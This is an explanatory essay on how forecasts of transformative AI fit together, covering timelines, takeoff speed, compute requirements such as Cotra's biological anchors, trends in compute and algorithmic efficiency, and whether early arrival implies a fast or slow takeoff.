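# Linked Forecasting Questions and the Scenarios They Produce for Transformative AI

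## Which forecasting questions are linked, and how can one answer constrain another?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), traces this definition to Holden Karnofsky, who proposed it in 2016. Researchers forecast such AI with expert surveys, prediction markets, and models of how much computing power developers will have. Most forecasts answer one question at a time, but the answers depend on each other. A forecast of when transformative AI will arrive usually implies something about how much the system will cost to train, and therefore about who could afford to train it.

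Four questions come up again and again:

- The date. When will AI reach some stated level? People in the field call a forecast of this kind "timelines".
- Takeoff speed. How much calendar time passes between that level and a much higher one?
- The compute requirement. How much effective compute does it take to train an AI that reaches the level? Compute is computing power, which for a training run researchers count in operations. Effective compute multiplies it by the efficiency gained from better algorithms, so a method that gets the same result from half the operations doubles the effective compute of every chip.
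- The builder. Which company or country gets there first, and how long is its lead over the nearest rival? (In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in 2025, the rivals are three to nine months behind.)

### Milestones

These questions can't be answered without specifying which level of AI they refer to. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor, a difference of 69 years.

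Vague words make this worse, and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) is the worst offender. For the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation of AI progress, the modelers mostly gave up on the word and defined narrower milestones instead. Four of them matter here:

- Automated Coder: an AI that can replace all the human programmers of a leading AI project.
- Superhuman AI Researcher: an AI that can do all the work of AI research, which makes human researchers unnecessary.
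- Top-Expert-Dominating AI: an AI at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- Superintelligence: an AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project puts a size on "far": the gap between the AI and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

The later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the Automated Coder as the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

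The length of a takeoff depends on which milestones mark its start and end. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) measures from the Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI and uses an estimate of 1.5 years, assuming no regulation and no diversion of compute to safety. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander (2026) starts from AGI, which he defines as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives even odds that AI will be obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields less than four years later. His median is ten years for AI that could advance technology by a century in one year if given labs and factories. These two forecasts are consistent because they share a starting point but end at different milestones.

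The choice of starting point can also make two forecasts look more different than they are. Suppose two people agree about every event, including the arrival of superintelligence in 2036, but define "AGI" differently. One applies the term to the AI of 2027, and so reports a short timeline and a nine-year takeoff. The other applies it to the AI of 2034, and reports a longer timeline and a two-year takeoff. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that people with the very shortest timelines tend to be forecasting a milder "AGI", which exaggerates the length of the takeoff they expect.

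Sarma and colleagues distinguish three kinds of milestone: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when it is deployed in widely used products; and when it measurably changes the economy or the balance of power. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. Similarly, a date for the Automated Coder is not a date for transformative AI, which Karnofsky defines by its effects on the world.

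Two forecasts of the same milestone may report different statistics. When the AI Futures Project revised its dates, some newspapers compared its old most likely year with its new median, a mistake that the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* tries to correct. A forecaster who thinks AI might take many decades has a median well after the most likely year, so part of the apparent delay came from comparing two different statistics.

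### Speed is not continuity

Takeoff speed is how long takeoff lasts, while continuity describes whether capabilities rise smoothly or in jumps. All four combinations are possible, since a fast or slow takeoff can be either smooth or jumpy. The examples below are invented.

| | Takeoff lasts a year | Takeoff lasts thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Every month AI does a somewhat larger share of AI research, until it does all of it | AI takes over a few more percent of research tasks each year |
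| In jumps | One new training method lifts AI from assistant to better than any expert between two models | Two or three breakthroughs, each with a sudden effect, and a decade of little progress between them |

People tend to overlook the possibility that takeoff could be both smooth and short. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson argues that progress without any sudden jump could still be steep enough for takeoff to last less than a year. He predicts a slower takeoff, with about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, then significantly superhuman AI within another year. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares smooth but fast progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

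The older vocabulary blurs the two ideas. In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, defined a "slow" takeoff as one where the world economy doubles in four years before it first doubles in one. At 3% growth a doubling takes more than twenty years, so his slow takeoff would be the fastest growth in history. *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* adds that a smooth takeoff may well finish at an earlier date, because AI that is already useful brings in resources for building more AI. A claim that links "slow takeoff" to a date therefore needs checking before use, because "slow" may mean smooth.

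### Three kinds of link

Some links are logical. For example, transformative AI cannot arrive by 2030 if it needs more compute than can exist by then. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) estimates that training runs of about 2×10²⁹ operations will likely be feasible by the end of the decade, and the top of its range for what chip production could support is 5×10³⁰. If transformative AI would take 10³² operations even with the best algorithms of 2030, it could not arrive by that year. This conclusion follows logically, but it depends on an estimate of the compute supply. Enough compute would not guarantee that transformative AI arrives by 2030, because developers might still not know how to build it.

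Other links are causal. Who leads AI development affects how fast it advances. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026). A leader that had to work with facilities like Horinger could run fewer experiments and would probably improve its AI more slowly. This comparison covers only two data centers, so it says little about China's total compute. Government involvement can also affect the pace. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimated that a unified American national project could, by the end of 2027, reach a scale of training otherwise expected around 2030.

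Two answers can also share a common cause, even when neither affects the other. If improvements to AI are hard to find, human researchers take longer to reach the first milestone and the AI researchers that follow them take longer to reach the next, so the first milestone comes later and the takeoff is slower. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, the conditions for a very fast takeoff, with each doubling of AI's boost to research taking at most about 0.7 times as long as the one before, held in 17% of all runs and in 35% of runs where AI surpassed the best human programmers in 2027. Some of that increase comes from the modelers' assumption that AIs which improve quickly at coding also tend to improve quickly at research judgment.

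A causal link and a common cause can produce the same correlation, and only an intervention reveals the difference. If governments held AI back by law for five years, transformative AI would arrive later, but improvements would be no harder to find, so the late arrival would be no reason to expect a slow takeoff.

### What two separate forecasts leave open

To say how strong a link is, forecasters need three sorts of probability. A marginal probability is the probability of one answer taken by itself, such as the 17% above. A conditional probability is the probability of one answer given that another is true, such as the 35%. A joint probability is the probability that several answers are all true. They fit together like this:

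P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

A forecaster who publishes only marginal probabilities leaves out a lot, as Alexander's figures show. He gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2034. He also gives a 50% chance that the diffusion gap, his term for the time between AGI and AI actually doing half of knowledge-work jobs, will be under ten years. These two figures don't determine the probability that both happen.

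| If early AGI... | Early AGI, short gap | Early AGI, long gap | Late AGI, short gap | Late AGI, long gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always brings a short gap | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| has no bearing on the gap | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| never brings a short gap | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Every row is consistent with both of Alexander's numbers. The combination could have any probability from 0% to 50%, and 25% is correct only if the two answers are independent, which is itself a substantive claim. Alexander thinks that AI improving itself could bring AGI early and that capable AI could organize its own adoption, which would favor the top row. On the other hand, he expects regulation to cause most of the long delays, and AGI that came early might meet laws and companies that had not had time to adjust.

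The probability that two events both happen cannot exceed the smaller of their individual probabilities, and cannot be less than the sum of those probabilities minus 100%. This range narrows as the individual probabilities approach 100%. Alexander gives a 75% chance of AGI by 2045 and a 75% chance that AI will outdo the top geniuses less than ten years after AGI, so the probability of both must be between 50% and 75%.

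In the top row of the table, we can add the medians, 2034 and ten years, to get a 50% probability that AI will do half of knowledge work by 2044. In the middle row, the medians imply only that this probability is between 25% and 75%, because in half of the cases one delay is short and the other long, and the total depends on exactly how short and how long they are. In the bottom row, the medians don't constrain the probability at all.

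Alexander makes a related inference from his medians. His median time from AGI to genius-beating AI (four years) is shorter than his median diffusion gap (ten years), and he concludes that in most futures superhuman AI arrives before AGI has finished spreading. The published percentages guarantee this order in only 25% of cases, because a 75% chance that superhuman AI takes less than ten years and a 50% chance that diffusion takes ten or more must overlap by at least 25 points. His conclusion may still be right, but it also depends on his argument that superintelligent AI would be very good at speeding up its own adoption. If very fast diffusion mostly happens because superhuman AI already exists, we should expect the order he describes.

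### What scenarios are for

A scenario is a set of answers, one to each question, that can all be true together. Convergence Analysis, a research group that recommends scenario planning for AI policy, values it mainly as a way to test plans against several futures when nobody knows which one will happen. Sarma and colleagues compare this to defense planning, where officials prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how probable it is. The combination of answers matters as well as each answer separately. For example, someone may prefer AGI in twenty years to AGI in five, but might want it sooner if AI turns out to be easy to make safe.

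Scenarios also expose contradictions in a person's own forecasts. If someone gives a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a 50% chance that it needs more compute than can exist by then, the second forecast caps the first at 50%, so one of them has to change. The survey medians of 2047 for machines that beat humans at every task and 2116 for the automation of all occupations look like a similar contradiction. Sarma and colleagues take the later date to include economic deployment, which would explain some of the gap. But the AI Futures Project gives the wording as all occupations becoming "fully automatable", and machines that beat humans at every task would seem to make every occupation automatable at about the same time. The surveyed researchers were probably reacting to the phrasing.

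Some forecasts that seem to contradict each other are consistent. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasters who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict faster gains on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. But a person can expect fast gains on benchmarks and still expect human-level AI to arrive late, if they think benchmarks measure little of what matters.

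Finally, a worked-out scenario helps people know what to watch for. Sarma and colleagues suggest two warning signs that should make planners revise any scenario with a late date: AI that completes several-week software projects on its own, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. They also want forecasters to ask more conditional questions, such as how the expected date would change under a different level of investment or a diplomatic agreement, because an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance can't tell whether anything they do would change that chance.

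## How does the computing power AI needs limit when it can arrive?

Forecasters can calculate the earliest date when transformative AI could arrive by estimating how much effective compute it needs and how fast effective compute is growing. Nobody knows how much it needs, so forecasters use a range of amounts, which gives them a range of dates.

### Biological anchors

People have long used the human brain to estimate how much computing power AI needs. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, compared how many operations per second computers and brains perform, and in 1988 he predicted human-level AI for 2010. By 1999 he had moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg made similar comparisons around 2000 and predicted it for the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project, in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), thinks these predictions have held up well compared with others of their time.

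Those comparisons were about the compute needed to run a mind. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the compute needed to train one, which is a much larger number. Her main formula was:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the number of operations the AI performs per "subjective second", meaning the amount of thinking a person does in one second. Cotra put the brain at about 10¹⁵ and the AI at about 10¹⁶, to allow for the cruder designs of 2020.
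- P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a neural network. Her central figure was 3×10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.
- K × P^α is the number of rounds of experience that a network of that size has to learn from. The constants K and α describe how the need for data grows with size.
- H is the "horizon length": how long each round lasts before anyone can tell whether the AI did well or badly.

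H, the horizon length, was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. An AI that learns to predict the next word gets feedback within about a second, but an AI that learns to run a company might have to wait years. The compute required is proportional to H, so a one-year horizon needs about 30 million times as much compute as a one-second horizon. Cotra's median requirement ranged from about 10³¹ to about 10³⁸ operations, depending on H.

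The short, medium and long horizons were three of Cotra's six "anchors". The other three were the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood, the computation performed over all of evolution, and a version of the formula in which the AI has about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. She gave each anchor a weight and reserved 10% for the possibility that all of them were too low.

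To get dates, she forecast how much a developer would spend on one training run, how many operations a dollar would buy, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the number of operations required. These forecasts give the largest affordable run in each year. The probability that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is the share of the requirement distribution that falls below the size of that year's run. The median was about 2050, while more aggressive inputs gave about 2040 and more conservative ones about 2090.

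Most forecasters now think 2050 is too late an estimate for transformative AI. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, attributes most of the error to one input, the growth rate of effective compute. Cotra's estimates implied growth of 3.6× a year, but John Crox checked them against Epoch AI's data and found growth of 10.7×. An increase of twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the distance from GPT-3 to the middle of Cotra's range, would take 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second.

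Cotra had been nearly right about spending and chip prices, but algorithms had improved by about 3× a year instead of the 1.3× she assumed. Her main source was a study of six image-recognition programs, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed that progress toward transformative AI would be slower than that. It was faster, probably because researchers had already found most of the easy improvements on that old task. She had warned that she spent the least time on this input. The strange-looking anchors attracted most of the criticism but mattered much less. Keeping only the anchor based on the human brain, with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result.

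More recent models have also moved toward earlier dates. Davidson's takeoff model builds on Cotra's and adds AI that speeds up research. It originally gave 2043, and gives 2030 with Crox's corrections. GATE, a similar model from Epoch AI, gives 2034.

### How fast compute and algorithms are growing

Most of the table's data comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated in November 2026. Orders of magnitude are convenient here because they can be added instead of multiplied like growth factors.

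| | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train the leading language models | 5× | 0.70 |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× | 0.54 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 0.17 |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | 0.40 |
| Total AI computing capacity in the world | about 3× | 0.48 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 3×, very uncertain | 0.48 |

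The first three rows are consistent, because 3.5 times as much money at 1.49 times as much computing per dollar buys about five times as much compute. World capacity tripled in 2025, but it can't keep tripling if chip additions grow by only 2.5× a year, so its growth should gradually slow toward that rate.

The last row has the weakest support. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, got 3× by tracking the cost of running open models of a given ability and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. This cost isn't quite the same quantity as the compute needed to train the models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar figures for training: a guess of 4× by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed halves every eight months, which is 2.8× a year. However, a review of the evidence in Epoch AI's newsletter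 gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×.

An efficiency gain of ten times a year seems too high. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two have broadly similar designs. Better training data may explain part of the estimated gain, and some inventions may also help more at larger scale. In one experiment, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3×10¹⁶. If most gains depend on scale in this way, much of what researchers count as algorithmic progress comes from growing compute and would fade if compute stopped growing. However, AI kept improving through a recent year in which training compute grew little, which fits the data explanation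 better.

### What will slow the growth

Training compute has grown faster than the world's supply of chips because the leading developers have taken a larger share of that supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about 4× a year and the world's about 3×. If both companies grew at OpenAI's rate from a combined 20% share, they would hold about 80% within five years and could then grow little faster than the world total.

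To keep growing 4× a year after that, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had started to accelerate economic growth dramatically. Funding is already getting tighter. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Companies whose capital spending exceeds their operating cash flow have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings.

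Chip production is another limit, because the number of machines that print advanced chips grows by only about 20% a year, according to Wiblin in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* The rent for an AI chip designed in 2022 rose by 50% between December 2025 and July 2026, even though much better chips were on the market, so demand must be growing faster than supply. Growth in chip sales has fallen from about 6× in 2023 to 2.5× since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

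Training runs have also been getting longer, by about 1.4× a year. This can't continue, because beyond about nine months a developer does better to wait for newer chips and algorithms. Epoch AI expects runs to reach that length around 2027. Without longer runs, the 5× annual growth would fall to about 3.6×, though researchers in a discussion published by Epoch AI estimate 2.5× to 3×.

Electricity and construction are less likely to limit AI compute in the next two years, because so much capacity is already being built. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, and Meta's Hyperion should have more than twice the computing capacity of today's largest data center by January 2028. But Epoch AI's best guess is that each further tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year of lead time, which would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about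 2035. A developer could still give a larger share of its chips to a single training run, so growth in training compute might slow later than growth in total compute.

Estimates of when compute growth will slow mostly fall between 2027 and 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from 2025, is at the late end. It argues that money, chips, data and energy all allow the trends to continue until 2030, unless investors lose confidence, regulation tightens or a supply runs short. *My AI Opinions* puts the bottleneck at about 2028. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Progress could still continue after a slowdown, because even with flat spending, developers would keep adding chips for years and the chips would keep getting better.

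### From a requirement to a date

Suppose developers gain 1.1 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year from the start of 2027, a little under the sum of 0.70 for training compute and 0.48 for algorithms. By the end of 2030 they will have gained 4.4. Suppose they then gain only 0.33 a year. This would happen if spending on training stayed flat, so that compute grew only with chip performance per dollar (0.17), and algorithmic progress fell to a third of its present rate (0.16).

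If transformative AI requires R orders of magnitude more computing power than developers have at the start of 2027, they reach that amount R ÷ 1.1 years later, provided R is at most 4.4. If R is larger, they reach it (R − 4.4) ÷ 0.33 years after the end of 2030.

| Orders of magnitude required | Date reached | Date if growth never slowed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | late 2029 | late 2029 |
| 6 | late 2035 | mid-2032 |
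| 9 | late 2044 | early 2035 |
| 12 | early 2054 | late 2037 |

Suppose the requirement is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 12 orders of magnitude, so that each order of magnitude has a probability of 1/12. The chance of arrival is then 1.1/12, or about 9%, in each year to the end of 2030, and 0.33/12, or just under 3%, in each year after that. The total chance of arrival by the end of 2030 is 37%, and the median arrival date is late 2035.

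The number 12 comes from a 2021 thought experiment by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. He asked people to imagine that the computers of 2020 had become a trillion (10^12) times more powerful while everyone's ideas stayed the same. He described five projects that researchers could then attempt, including an enormous language model, a simulation of evolution and a rough copy of a scanned brain, and asked how likely it was that at least one would produce transformative AI. Anyone who answers "very likely" believes that the computing power required is probably less than 12 orders of magnitude above the 2020 level. To rule out an early date, they need a reason to put all of that probability near the top of the range, because a lower requirement would be met sooner.

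The starting year matters a lot. If effective compute grew 10.7× a year from the start of 2020 to the start of 2027, developers have already gained about seven of Kokotajlo's twelve orders of magnitude. Someone who spread their probability evenly from 0 to 12 orders of magnitude in 2020, and has since only ruled out the values AI has passed, has about five left and should expect transformative AI by early 2032. The example spreads the probability evenly over a further 12 orders of magnitude from 2027, which is a much more cautious view.

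### Why arrival might be either soon or much later

Some forecasters conclude that transformative AI will come either in the next few years or much later. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* argues that growth in investment and in the research workforce will start to hit bottlenecks around 2030, so either AGI arrives by about then or progress slows significantly. *Slowdown After 2028* adds that it would take another 20 to 25 years to repeat the scaling of the roughly six years after ChatGPT.

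In the example above, if transformative AI has not arrived by the end of 2030, the requirement could then lie anywhere from 4.4 to 12. The midpoint of that range, 8.2, corresponds to mid-2042, so four years without transformative AI move the median forecast almost seven years later.

Published forecasts often have this shape. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gives a 10% chance that the Automated Coder arrives by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. His probability rises by an average of 8 percentage points a year between mid-2027 and mid-2032, then by less than 1 point a year until 2085. His reasons include possible mistakes in the model and data shortages, as well as compute.

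"Soon or much later" overstates the case, because the example still has a 27.5% chance of arrival in the ten years from 2031 to 2040, compared with 37% before and 36% after. The yearly chance drops when growth slows and then stays flat.

The arrival date depends heavily on whether algorithmic progress slows along with growth in compute. If algorithms kept improving 3× a year after 2030, developers would gain 0.65 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.33, and would meet a requirement of 9 orders of magnitude in early 2038 instead of late 2044. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that algorithmic progress will slow. In their model, spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress, so the length of the tasks that AI can do grows in proportion to compute. Using OpenAI's projection of its own compute, they find that AI able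 to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability arrives seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests. They are most likely to be wrong if AI can speed up its own improvement without more chips, which their model assumes it can't.

The slowdown in compute growth also depends on how well AI is doing. If the requirement is 5, AI in 2030 will be close to transformative and probably very profitable, so investors may pay to keep compute growing. If the requirement is 10, they have less reason to. Requirements just above 4.4 would then be met soon after 2030, while much larger ones would still take much longer. Arrival dates in between would become less likely, and "soon or much later" would be a more accurate description.

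### Is this the right quantity to estimate?

Effective compute measures every new idea by how much it reduces the compute that existing methods need. This works for an improvement that gets the same result with fewer operations, but it works badly if transformative AI needs a method that nobody has yet, because today's methods might then fail with any amount of compute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and an early critic of Cotra's method, expected that a new method would be needed. Nobody could build an airplane in 1900, but many people could in 1920, and a forecast of engine power alone would not have predicted when that changed.

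Holden Karnofsky replied, in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made about how people would build transformative AI. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he also defends the method as a way to put bounds on the date. He argues that if today's methods would work at some price, the date when developers can pay that price is roughly the latest date, and a better method could only make it earlier. This defense is reasonable, but it fails if today's methods wouldn't work at any price, and an even spread from 0 to 12 orders of magnitude gives that possibility no probability. Someone who is only 80% sure that 12 more orders of magnitude would be enough should cut the yearly chances from 9% and 3% to about 7% and 2%, then add some probability for the discovery of a new method.

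So far the evidence favors Cotra on this point. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds no change of method since 2020 large enough to break the trends. But Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late. He expected that either deep learning would pay off quickly or researchers would find something better, and the first seems to be happening.

A newer method estimates the requirement from trends in AI performance instead of from brains. METR, an organization that tests AI, measures an AI's "time horizon", which is how long human professionals take to do tasks that the AI completes half the time. The AI Futures Project extrapolates the trend in time horizons to a level it thinks would be enough for an Automated Coder, and uses the effective compute at that point as the requirement.

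The result is sensitive to how fast time horizons grow. In mid-2026 the best AIs had time horizons of 12 to 24 hours. Going from 16 hours to ten working years (20,000 hours) takes about ten doublings. Time horizons doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and have doubled about every four months since. At 1.1 orders of magnitude a year, the faster trend implies a requirement of about 3.8 orders of magnitude and the slower one about 6.6. Starting from 2027 as before, developers would meet the lower requirement in mid-2030 and the higher one in late 2037. The gap is this large because only the later date falls after the slowdown.

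Time horizons are probably better evidence than synapse counts, because they measure what AI can do. But forecasters still have to guess how long a horizon transformative AI needs, and METR has run short of tasks hard enough to test the best models. Its tasks are also mostly well-specified software work, and AIs do much worse at messier jobs. For example, an AI that Andon Labs put in charge of a café in Stockholm ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them, and spent about $16,000 of its $18,000 in two months. If transformative AI has to be good at that kind of work too, it could need much more computing power than the software trend implies.

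## Do short timelines point to a fast takeoff or a slow one?

If transformative AI arrives early, the takeoff will probably be fast. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has argued the opposite. He and those who expect a fast takeoff disagree about how much unused computing power there will be, but they are also answering slightly different questions. Altman was asking what happens if developers hurry, while most arguments for a fast takeoff start from what we could infer from an early arrival about how hard AI is to improve.

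### The argument that sooner means slower

In OpenAI's February 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman sorted futures by whether AGI comes soon or late and whether the takeoff is then slow or fast. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought early AGI with a slow takeoff was the safest combination. He expected early AGI to bring a slower takeoff because companies would find it easier to coordinate and there would be less of a compute overhang, meaning available but unused computing power or efficiency gains.

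Rose Hadshar and Alex Lintz (2023) expanded this sentence into a full argument in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*. Neither of them fully accepted the argument, and they had no contact with OpenAI's leaders, but they tried to write a version that Altman would recognize as his own reasoning.

Their argument about coordination starts from 2023, when only a handful of companies could build the most advanced AI. All of them were Western, most took the risks seriously, and they needed so much compute that they were easy to identify. These advantages might fade. As AI becomes more profitable and the barriers to entry fall, new companies enter, employees leave to start rivals, and Chinese developers may catch up. A few similar companies could agree to go slowly once AI became dangerous, for example by capping how fast capabilities grow each year, as Altman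 and two colleagues had suggested. A large and varied group would find such an agreement much harder to reach.

On overhang, Hadshar and Lintz argue that the supply of compute might jump later, because of a new computing technology or a sudden flood of investment. A developer that suddenly has far more compute can suddenly build far more capable AI. (A ban on large training runs could have the same effect once it ended.)

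Hadshar and Lintz admit that a slow takeoff that started late would be safer still, because it would leave more time to prepare, but they argue that a late takeoff is less likely to be slow. Their case therefore also depends on a year during the takeoff being more valuable than a year before it. They suggest that it is, because safety researchers could experiment on very powerful AI and governments tend to regulate what already exists. If hurrying removes a year before the takeoff and adds six months to the takeoff itself, it helps only if time during the takeoff is more than twice as valuable as time before it.

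The coordination argument assumes that companies able to slow down together would choose to. In the online discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a commenter thought that OpenAI had both shortened timelines and made coordination harder by releasing ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, thinks that if a company built very powerful AI and held it back, there is a good chance that it would leak or that someone would steal it (quoted in TheZvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). If it were stolen, an agreement among the leading companies would not slow down the thieves.

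*Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, an article from February 2024, also criticized Altman's own conduct. He was raising money to make more AI chips, which seems odd if you worry about having too much compute. The article's author later added that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. This is a fair criticism of Altman, but it doesn't refute his argument. Chips that developers use as soon as they get them bring the date forward rather than create an overhang, and Altman thought an earlier date was safer.

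### Two meanings of "overhang"

Some readers of Altman's post couldn't see why short timelines would mean less overhang. In 2023 developers could still increase their spending on compute many times over. If AGI had arrived then, they could have scaled it up very quickly, so the overhang would have been large.

The confusion arose because people use the word in two ways. It can mean room to scale, which is the gap between the compute that the first AGI used and the most that developers could have gathered at the time. It can also mean room for better designs, which is the gap between what the first AGI used and what a much more efficient design would need. The first AGI will probably waste compute, and if it can help find better designs, it can improve a great deal without any new chips.

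In the invented example below, the most efficient possible design takes 10²⁶ operations to train.

| | Early AGI | Late AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train the first AGI | 10²⁸ | 10³² |
| Largest training run that developers could manage | 10³⁰ | 10³² |
| Room to scale, in orders of magnitude | 2 | 0 |
| Room for better designs, in orders of magnitude | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 4 | 6 |

If AGI arrives early, there is more room left to scale, while if it arrives late, there is more room left for better designs. Altman is therefore right under the second meaning but wrong under the first.

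The sum of the two gaps supports Altman's view, whatever the particular numbers are. The compute used by the first AGI cancels out, leaving the gap between the largest possible training run and the most efficient design. The largest possible run grows over time, so a later AGI has more total room to improve.

But an AI with six orders of magnitude to gain might still take a long time to gain them. Developers can scale up as fast as they can get chips, but someone has to discover a better design. If AGI arrives late and is inefficient, then researchers have spent many extra years failing to find the efficient design, which suggests that it is hard to find.

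### The argument that sooner means faster

Forethought's January 2026 research note, *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, gives reasons to expect slower takeoffs on longer timelines. It compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 future, AI improves very rapidly, mostly through better software. Progress after automation is probably slower in the 2035 future and slower still in the 2045 one, where people might be able to use a lot of human-level AI labor during the takeoff. Forethought calls the note rough and is less confident in it than in its usual work.

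AI can speed up its own development in three ways: by improving software, by designing better chips, and by building more chip factories. Software is the fastest, because researchers can test a new training method in days or weeks, while a chip factory takes years to build. Forethought expects AI to automate the faster kinds of work first. An early takeoff would therefore come mainly from better software, while a late one is more likely to depend on chip production.

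This argument is strongest if AI automates software research fairly soon but the result is disappointing, because the world would then have to wait for the slower feedback from chips and factories. The argument is weaker if AI automates software research late, which is how Forethought defines its later futures. Software improvement would then start late but could still run at full speed, perhaps helped by automated chip factories.

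Forethought's stronger reason is that hard-to-find improvements delay the first milestone and also slow the takeoff. Suppose researchers need 12 improvements to automate AI research and 12 more to reach superintelligence, and automated researchers work ten times as fast as people. If people need six months for each improvement, the first milestone is six years away and the takeoff lasts about seven months. If they need a year for each, the first milestone is twelve years away and the takeoff lasts over fourteen months.

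The expected slowdown in compute growth is a third reason. Suppose superintelligence takes 2 orders of magnitude more effective compute than the first milestone. If developers gain 1.1 orders of magnitude a year, they get there in 1.8 years. If growth slows to 0.33 a year after 2030, they need about 6 years. The last column of the table is for the case where AI that reaches the first milestone makes algorithms improve five times as fast.

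| First milestone reached | Length of takeoff | Length if algorithms improve five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | 1.8 years | 8 months |
| End of 2029 | 3.7 years | 8 months |
| End of 2030 or later | 6.1 years | 2.1 years |

Automated research shortens every takeoff, but the late ones still last about three times as long as the early ones.

These figures probably exaggerate the difference. They assume that spending stays flat after 2030 even if AI has reached the first milestone, but investors who saw AI doing the work of AI researchers would probably pay for many more chips. The slowdown might also come later. In a Hinton Lecture in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said that there is "really no evidence" of a slowdown in the next four years, and that progress is reasonably likely to continue for another ten years before one, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely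 to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). If growth stayed at 1.1 until 2036, a takeoff that began in 2033 would be as fast as one that began in 2028.

### How a late takeoff could be fast

The AI Futures Project's simulations tend to produce faster takeoffs when AI arrives early, but in December 2025 the project's Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that part of him expects the reverse. He reasoned that on longer timelines, vast amounts of compute will have accumulated and the first methods to succeed will probably use it inefficiently, so he would expect an extremely fast takeoff.

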